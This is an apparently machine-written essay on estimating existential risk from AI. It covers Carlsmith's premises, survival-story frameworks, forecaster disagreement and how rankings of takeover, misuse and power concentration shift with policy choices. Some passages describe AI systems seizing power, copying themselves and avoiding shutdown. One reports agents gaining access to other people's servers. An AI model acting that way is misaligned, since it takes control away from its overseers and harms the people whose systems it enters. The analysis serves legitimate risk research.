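Carlsmith notes that $1 trillion in damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which is far short of the loss of all human power. But he thinks a world that had let things get that bad would be in a dire position. The events of 2026 don't narrow the range much, because governments and the public have shown they can react to AI but have not yet had to correct a system that resisted them.

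By contrast, even if advances in AI made everyone certain that people could build such systems, the change in the first premise would raise Carlsmith's total only from 5 percent to 7.9 percent. In May 2022 he announced that his estimate had risen above 10 percent, without giving new figures for the six premises. He must therefore have become more worried about at least one later premise, or about scenarios that don't fit the six.

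### Objections to multiplying

Premises often depend on one another, and people may not take this into account. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the world's institutions are competent. Competent institutions let a major AI failure happen 10 percent of the time, and if one happens, they fail to correct it 10 percent of the time. For incompetent institutions, both figures are 90 percent. Averaged over the two cases, each kind of failure is 50 percent likely, and multiplying gives 25 percent. But the true chance of both is 41 percent, because a major failure is evidence that the institutions are incompetent. Someone who estimates the fifth premise without assuming the fourth is true will make this mistake.

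The number of premises can also affect the result. People hesitate to give any claim a very high probability, so each additional premise tends to lower the final probability. Ten premises at 90 percent each multiply to about 35 percent. Carlsmith tested this by reducing his argument to three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 percent, and again got about 5 percent. This is a weak check, as he partly concedes, because he was already used to thinking in six steps. He also warns that an argument with very few premises can hide how many things have to happen.

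Catastrophe could also happen in ways the chain doesn't cover. Carlsmith therefore calls his figure a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two for other ways AI could seize power. He leaves out misuse. Nate Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, considers 5 percent much too low. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects that Carlsmith should ask how people could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, rather than how they might avoid one. A world that avoids catastrophe until 2070 might still be in danger afterward.

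A premise also affects the total less when other routes can lead to catastrophe. If an independent route has a 20 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, raising the probability of Carlsmith's fifth premise from 10 to 80 percent raises the total only from 21 to 28 percent, a factor of 1.3. Without that route, the total would rise by a factor of 8.

Critics also complain of false precision. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, from Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, argues that nothing in the past resembles extinction by AI closely enough to supply a base rate, and that animal extinctions and industrial accidents can't be used to estimate whether people will lose control of a superintelligence. Carlsmith accepts part of this criticism. His central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood, and when he tried low and high values for the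 premises, his overall estimate ranged from about 1 to about 40 percent.

*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, a brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends giving two numbers when ignorance is the main problem. Suppose a die has one side with a star, two blank sides and three hidden sides. The "belief" in rolling a star is one in six, because only one side is known to have a star. The "plausibility" is four in six, because all three hidden sides could have stars too. A wide gap between the two numbers shows how little anyone knows, which a single probability would hide.

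Estimates of the total risk vary widely. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares estimates from 1,321 AI researchers and 241 language models. The middle 90 percent of the researchers' estimates ranged from 0 to 70 percent, with a median of 5 percent. Most of the models' estimates fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. The models' agreement is weak evidence that the risk is near 10 percent, because they were trained on much of the same text.

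An average can also hide how uncertain the premises are. Suppose two independent premises each have a true probability of either 10 or 90 percent, and we can't tell which. Each averages 50 percent, so the product is 25 percent. But the four possible combinations give 1, 9, 9 and 81 percent, so the risk is below 10 percent in three cases out of four. Bates applies this reasoning to out-of-control AI in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* and concludes that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3 percent. The average of 25 percent in the example is still the right number for deciding how much to spend on safety, though, because the 81 percent case might be the real one. Bates's method is more useful for showing how much we could gain by finding out which case we are in.

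Defenders of explicit numbers reply that the numbers make disagreements easier to work on. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* gives an example from California, where oil companies, environmental groups and fishermen had argued for decades about what to do with old offshore platforms. A shared model helped them focus on specific assumptions, and 20 of 22 organisations ended up supporting the same plan. But they could study the platforms and the fish around them, while nobody can observe a superintelligence yet. The weights calculated from Carlsmith's premises show where informed people disagree, but not who is right.

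### Counting the ways to survive

Carlsmith's argument lists what must happen for a catastrophe. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, instead list what could save humanity over the next few thousand years. They start from two premises: AI will become extremely powerful, and extremely powerful AI will destroy humanity. By destruction they mean extinction, near-extinction or a loss of autonomy, but not a world where AI governs people who still run their own lives. Each of their four "survival stories" makes one of the two premises false:

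| Survival story | How humanity survives | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful | AI keeps improving, with great talent and money behind it |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research | Everyone in the race has a reason to continue |
| Alignment | AI systems' goals keep them from destroying humanity | Competition for resources and attempts to control AI create conflict |
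| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable dangerous systems | More powerful AI needs more reliable safeguards, and reliability has limits |

Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail. If each has a 50 percent chance of working once the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 0.5⁴, or about 6 percent. The result is 0.01 percent for someone who gives each story a 90 percent chance and 66 percent for someone who gives each a 10 percent chance.

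This is still a product of conditional probabilities, so the objections about dependence and precision apply here too. Cappelen and colleagues point out that denying any premise in a similar argument by the philosopher Leonard Dung produces a survival story. But the starting point can influence the answer. Someone who has no idea and answers 50 percent to every question gets a 1.6 percent chance of catastrophe from Carlsmith's six premises and 6.25 percent from the four survival stories. Grossi (2025) argues in *What are the odds?* that even 6.25 percent would be too low for such a person, because of how the four layers of safety relate to one another.

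Carlsmith's estimate of the risk is also too low if it omits a route to catastrophe, while Cappelen and colleagues' estimate is too high if it omits a way humanity could survive. If a fifth survival story had a 50 percent chance of working when the other four failed, their 6 percent estimate would fall to 3 percent. They accept that there could be other stories but doubt that adding them would justify strong optimism.

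A survival story affects the estimated danger through its chance of failing. Raising its chance of success from 10 to 19 percent reduces the danger by a tenth, because its chance of failure falls from 90 to 81 percent. The same nine-point increase from 90 to 99 percent reduces the danger by nine tenths, because its chance of failure falls from 10 to 1 percent. So whether a safeguard works 90 or 99 percent of the time matters a great deal, even if people already trust it.

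Cappelen and colleagues use their framework to argue that optimists need a lot of confidence. If the two plateaus together have at most an 80 percent chance of saving humanity, alignment and oversight together must have at least a 75 percent chance to keep the danger below 5 percent. This is less demanding than it sounds, because a 50 percent chance for alignment and a 50 percent chance for oversight if alignment fails combine to give 75 percent.

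*AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025) observes that this approach reverses the usual debate by assuming destruction and asking what could prevent it. That assumption needs its own defence. Critics in the same journal doubted that powerful AI would come into destructive conflict with people, and Cappelen and colleagues replied that humanity could hardly deter AI systems far more powerful than itself.

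### Why forecasters did not converge

In the spring of 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 22 people to argue about AI risk for eight weeks, to try to find out which premises divided them. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the study. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two AI specialists. The 11 worried participants were all specialists, referred by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by others in the effective altruism movement. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

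The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, while the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Six worried participants lowered their estimates. Three of them explained that officials and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, which changed their premise about how society responds but had little to do with the sceptics' arguments.

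Participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their minds. They looked mostly for ones that events would settle by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5 percent. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 matched only part of this description, because the agents gained access to other people's servers but could still be shut down.

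Even a good crux may leave a large gap. In an example from the study, a sceptic starts with an estimate of 1 percent and thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the answer to some question will be yes. A yes would raise the estimate to about 3.4 percent, and a no would lower it to 0.4 percent. The question is informative by the study's standards, but even after a yes the sceptic's estimate would be far below 20 percent.

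Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that the disagreement may partly reflect deeper differences in worldview. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the fact that humans had often driven less intelligent species to extinction when they arrived in a new place, including large mammals on most continents. This group also trusted theoretical arguments with many steps more than the sceptics did, who wanted to see dangerous behaviour demonstrated. The two groups understood each other's arguments well, so the disagreement was not mainly a misunderstanding.

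One of the most informative questions for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because trusted people changing their minds would signal new evidence, though wanting to agree with friends could also contribute. Carlsmith has a similar worry about his own views, since most people he discusses AI risk with are already concerned about it.

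If worldviews matter this much, varying one premise at a time understates the disagreement, because someone who expects societies to recover from shocks will lower both the fourth and fifth of Carlsmith's premises. Using the superforecasters' figures for only those two premises reduces his total from 5 percent to about 0.25 percent.

But the study doesn't show that single premises are unimportant, since a question can matter a great deal and still have no answer by 2030. The sample was also small, and Rosenberg and colleagues chose people who disagreed strongly. The participants could still name specific points of dispute: how soon AI will far surpass humans, how often it will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. The journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), appeared in *Risk Analysis*.

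The sceptics and the worried participants mostly agreed that powerful AI is coming. The median sceptic gave a 90 percent chance that AI would surpass human thinking in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 88 percent. Like the superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's premises, these sceptics were not optimistic about everything. They seem to differ from the worried group mainly in how much time and power they think people will have to respond. In the September 2026 version of their podcast study, Truong and colleagues trace the dispute between Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy to similar questions, including how fast AI will improve and whether people can recover from its failures.

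### Different outcomes, different weights

How much a premise matters can also depend on the outcome being considered. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) reject any universal formula that multiplies AI's capability, autonomy, access and other factors. They argue that each factor's importance depends on the route, how people deploy the AI and the outcome. An AI's autonomy, for example, matters much more for takeover than for misuse. They give no probability of extinction and ask for separate evidence that a failure would start, spread, defeat attempts to stop it and leave no chance of recovery.

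The weight of the last of these steps depends on the outcome being considered. If there is a 5 percent chance that AI causes civilisation to collapse, and estimates of the survivors' chance of never recovering run from 1 to 50 percent, the risk of permanent collapse runs from 0.05 to 2.5 percent. The premise about recovery then has a weight of 50. It has no weight in a scenario where people stay alive and prosperous but permanently lose their influence, which depends instead on whether they keep a realistic way to get it back.

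Rosenberg and colleagues' strict definition of catastrophe excludes such a scenario. It counted only human extinction, or a population below one million or a world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. When they asked about the next thousand years and included a halving of the population or very low well-being, the sceptics' median was 30 percent and the worried group's was 40 percent. They changed the period and the outcomes together, so we can't tell which did more to narrow the gap.

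## How the ranking of threats changes with the premises

Changing a premise can reorder the threats, because it can matter much more to some threats than to others. The table varies five premises one at a time and keeps the others as they are in the scenarios.

| Changed premise | Takeover | Misuse | Gradual disempowerment | Power concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents don't act together | Falls sharply | Little change | Little change | Little change |
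| Competition is weaker | Falls | Falls slightly | Falls | Falls if rivals agree, rises if one absorbs the rest |
| States are more capable | Falls | Falls | Unclear | Rises unless law limits the state |
| Publics are active | Falls if a warning comes first | Little change | Falls, especially if people act early | Falls while rulers still need human staff |
| Institutions have other reasons to serve people | Little change | Little change | Falls sharply | Falls if the reasons are laws and elections |

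AI takeover becomes much harder if AI agents don't act together. The other threats don't require the agents to coordinate themselves, since an attacker or would-be dictator can coordinate them, and markets can cause harm without anyone planning it. In the podcast arguments that Truong and colleagues studied, eight speakers on the optimistic side held that AI has no will of its own, so the danger to civilisation comes from people misusing it. Pessimists often fear misuse too, in addition to the danger from autonomous AI.

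AI without goals of its own might be easier to misuse. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that a vastly capable AI with a stable goal of resisting misuse would mostly succeed, whereas a system without goals can't deliberately resist.

Weaker competition gives everyone more room for caution, but its effect on the concentration of power depends on why competition weakened. An agreement between competitors leaves several centres of power in place, but power becomes more concentrated if one competitor defeats or buys the others.

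A more capable state can screen orders for dangerous materials and contain outbreaks. Its effect on gradual disempowerment is unclear, because it could tax AI and protect jobs, or replace its own officials and soldiers with AI sooner. Chin matches safeguards to features of each risk and lists customer identity checks under intentional harm. These checks would do little about gradual disempowerment, which can happen without anyone intending harm.

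The ranking in the last row depends on what the other reasons are. Courts and elections can stop a small group from taking over if they remain binding. If the rulers are merely kind, people may live well but have no way to replace them.

### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose that each of three threats is the product of three factors:

- Takeover = unified aims × racing × failed correction
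- Misuse = intent × AI help × failed defence
- Power concentration = racing × capable state × failed correction

| Change | Takeover | Misuse | Power concentration |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Every factor is 0.5 | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Racing falls to 0.25 | 6.25% | 12.5% | 6.25% |
| Racing returns to 0.5, state capability rises to 0.9 and failed defence falls to 0.2 | 12.5% | 5% | 22.5% |

The numbers are invented, so only the changes in ranking matter. Halving the figure for racing makes misuse the top threat, although misuse is no more likely than before. In the last row, a stronger state protects people better from attackers, but power concentration becomes the largest threat.

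"Failed correction" refers to people failing to correct an AI in the takeover product, but to people failing to correct a government or company in the power concentration product. A capable state might be much better at correcting AI but no better at correcting itself. If the value for failed correction in takeover also fell to 0.2 in the last row, takeover would drop to 5 percent and power concentration would stay at 22.5 percent.

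Gradual disempowerment would need a separate calculation, perhaps multiplying the probabilities of racing, of institutions serving people only because they need them, and of correction failing. If the last two were each 0.5, gradual disempowerment would be as likely as takeover in every row of the table.

### Rankings that people defend

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson estimates that humans losing all power despite solved alignment is about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a misalignment catastrophe. He calls his notes very rough and spent only a couple of days on them.

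The tenfold gap depends on his premises that people will keep owning the machines, that a few leaders can coordinate, and that there will be time to respond. Given the last premise, he suggests leaving most of the work on gradual disempowerment until later, because it will be easier to understand once it begins. A takeover or coup, by contrast, may be unstoppable by the time anyone notices it. His advice is good only if people keep the ability to respond while they wait.

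The number of leading companies also affects Davidson's ranking. When he tries to write the strongest version of the story he doubts, he imagines about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs of countries. Having that many actors makes it harder for one group to seize everything, but also harder for all of them to agree to stop a slow loss of control. Someone who expects such a world should rank the two threats closer together than Davidson does.

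Narayanan and Kapoor start from a different premise, that AI mainly amplifies what people and organisations already want. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they conclude that, if so, inequality, mass surveillance, concentrated power and democratic decline are "far more important" than catastrophic risks. They think these four harms are unlikely to be existential but are still extremely serious.

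"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks it discusses, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could reveal this, whereas more research probably wouldn't remove the uncertainty about nuclear war. The paper's example of a speculative risk is an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question. The example supports doing research more strongly than it supports giving misalignment a low priority in the meantime, because astronomers had to take the asteroid seriously to find out that it was harmless.

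An expert survey shows how a premise about society's response can change a ranking of threats. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks over the next five years (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The experts judged each risk twice, first assuming that companies and governments would add no new safeguards, then assuming they would add practical and cost-effective ones.

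The experts rated competitive dynamics as tied for the most severe risk without new safeguards. Their estimate of its chance of causing a catastrophe fell from 16.6 percent without safeguards to 7 percent with them, while their estimate for power centralisation fell only from 18 to 11 percent. They apparently thought ordinary policy could restrain competition more easily than it could keep power from centralising. Environmental harm and unemployment with inequality were not among the five most severe risks without safeguards, but they stayed above 10 percent with them, while misalignment fell to 9 percent.

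The differences are small compared with the uncertainty, and experts may have imagined different safeguards. The survey also counted damage above $100 billion as a catastrophe, a threshold low enough to include Hurricane Katrina. The survey's results are therefore weak evidence about extinction or permanent loss of control.

### Restricting access or building resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor's ranking leads them to prefer resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover from it, over restricting who can get powerful AI. They give three main objections to restriction:

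1. Many organisations already know how to build capable models. As training gets cheaper, governments would need ever harsher rules to keep models out of the wrong hands.
2. If most products depend on a few permitted models, a flaw in one model affects all of them. A leak also does more damage if society has relied on keeping the model secret.
3. Restriction gives a few companies more of the market and most of the access needed for safety research.

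Their alternatives include stronger security for hospitals and power grids, screening of synthetic DNA orders, and early warning systems. These measures work against attackers whether or not they use AI.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published in May 2026, concedes that restricting advanced models may help briefly by giving defenders a head start. But resilience needs many agencies to cooperate, and the paper's own doubts about the American government make that a serious problem for its position. A restriction may need only one order from the executive, as the Commerce Department showed the following month, whereas resilience requires thousands of hospitals and towns to improve their own defences.

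The choice therefore depends partly on which threat someone ranks first. Someone who mainly fears an engineered pandemic may value a delay of a few months, because a vaccine takes time. Someone who mainly fears power concentration has more reason to worry about who decides which models the public may use. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that neither concentrated nor widespread access is automatically safe, because the outcome depends on whether people can hold those in control accountable and contest their decisions.

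### Measures that can backfire

Publishing model weights can spread power and help independent researchers study safety. It also gives attackers the same models, and it could make a dangerous superintelligence harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this last risk and recommend promoting open models cautiously while being ready to change course. But nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them.

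Alignment research can backfire too. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that many current techniques make AI more useful to whoever controls it, including someone with terrible aims. For example, safety researchers often want an AI to let people correct its goals, but this could also let a dictator give it new ones. They count a seizure of power by an AI's owners as misuse, so much of the danger they describe is power concentration. Their argument implies that successful alignment research could shift the danger from AI systems to their owners, though it doesn't show that the research is a mistake.

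The clearest case is centralising AI development under one state. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares a single Western project with several competing ones:

| Effect of having one project | Why it might help | Why it might backfire |
|---|---|---|
| Racing in the West | No rival Western projects remain | Companies lose a reason to compete on safety |
| Racing with China | Pooled computing power could give the United States a longer lead and time to slow down | China could centralise and speed up too |
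| Theft of models | One project could get the best government security | It would be a more tempting target |
| Power | Legal checks could limit the project | Leaders could ignore the checks once the project is powerful |

A single project would also have fewer outside experts who could notice if someone had secretly made its AI loyal to one person. Forethought's best guess is that centralising would do more harm than good because of power concentration, though it is very uncertain. The effect on takeover risk is also unclear, since less racing at home might mean more racing with China. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) warns that a careless or insecure project could damage national security more than the status quo does.

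Other Forethought work is more favourable to a multinational project. *AGI and World Government* argues that if the first AGI project could turn into a world government, it would be better for a coalition of democracies to run it under temporary rules. *An international project to develop AGI* tentatively calls an international project the best feasible option, but still names concentration of power as a main worry. A coalition would make it harder for one president to misuse the project, but its members would still have to give up their power when the temporary rules expired.

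### Measures that help under most premises

Some measures are useful whichever threat is largest. The joint statement by Narayanan, Kapoor and the *AI 2027* team in Asterisk supported audits, government expertise, and legal protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers. Both sides also agreed that current AI must not control critical systems on its own, and that governments should watch for rapid AI self-improvement happening in secret.

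Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call a measure that lowers both takeover and misuse risk a "uniform improvement". They suggest reducing AI races, requiring outside risk assessments before deployment and clarifying who is liable for harm. These measures should reduce one danger without making the other worse.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues look for measures that cost little if automated AI research turns out to be harmless. They also reject new regulators that a small group of companies could exploit. One proposal is to develop ways for rivals to check how each other's AI chips are used without revealing secrets. Even by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on this. Such checks could make an agreement possible if rivals are in an assurance game, and would waste little money if they aren't.

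But a measure called "low-regret" may still be risky. Fist and colleagues also want the United States to extend its lead over China, to gain influence in negotiations and time to manage risks. This could backfire if it provokes China into racing, as Rendall and colleagues fear.

Measures that everyone accepts may also be too weak. An audit can reveal that a model is dangerous, but somebody still needs the power and the will to stop its use. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) proposes two broader goals, that people keep meaningful agency as they live alongside AI and that relations between rival powers be stable enough to make this possible. Most camps could accept both goals and still disagree about whether to restrict models or centralise their development.

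### Choosing when the worldview is uncertain

The usual way to choose a policy under uncertainty is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add the results, and pick the policy with the highest total. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust such probabilities and reject this method for AI, partly because nobody knows whether some policies would help or harm. They also doubt that compromise will work, since a policy halfway between two worldviews may fail under both. They prefer policies that remain useful, or at least harmless, if their main assumptions are wrong.

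*Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of climate economics, describes two other rules that need no probabilities. The max-min rule picks the policy whose worst possible result is least bad. The min-max regret rule measures how far each policy falls short of the best available policy in each possible world, then picks the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest.

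The scores below are invented, with 10 as the best possible result:

| Policy | AI would try to take over | Leaders would abuse AI | AI is a normal technology | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One state project | 6 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| Open release of models | 0 | 7 | 8 | 0 | 6 |
| Audits and incident reports | 3 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Long ban on advanced AI | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

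Someone who gives the first world an 80 percent chance and the others 10 percent each would choose the state project, which scores 5.1 on average. Someone equally confident that AI is a normal technology would choose open release, which scores 7.1. Under the max-min rule the best choice is the ban, and under the regret rule it is audits. According to the climate review, the max-min rule is often too conservative, and following it here would mean giving up much of AI's benefit to gain one point in the worst case.

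The regret rule has a weakness too, because removing open release from the options makes audits and the ban tie, although neither has changed. Both rules also depend on scores that people with different worldviews would assign differently. The rules are therefore best at showing which policies only a confident person should choose.

In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) collected varied scenarios of power concentration, loss of control, and biological and cyber attacks, then asked what a government would need to be able to do in each one. They avoid predicting which crisis will come, noting that an influenza pandemic topped Britain's list of risks from 2008 to 2020, yet preparations for it did not allow for the spread of Covid by people without symptoms.

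Several decision rules gave nearly the same priorities. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of them. The main exception was a rule that counted only actions able to stop a crisis outright. Mobilising institutions met that standard in 4 percent of scenarios, compared with 32 percent for containing AI already in use.

If this result holds, governments could begin preparing before they agree on a worldview. The evidence is thin, because the team rated only 13 of 65 possible government abilities, each at most twice. The method also assumes that the government is trying to prevent the catastrophe, but in power concentration scenarios it may be causing it. A president who can mobilise every institution and shut down any AI could use that power to stop a takeover or to disable an opponent's systems, so courts and legislatures need enough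 independence and technical expertise to challenge the president's orders.
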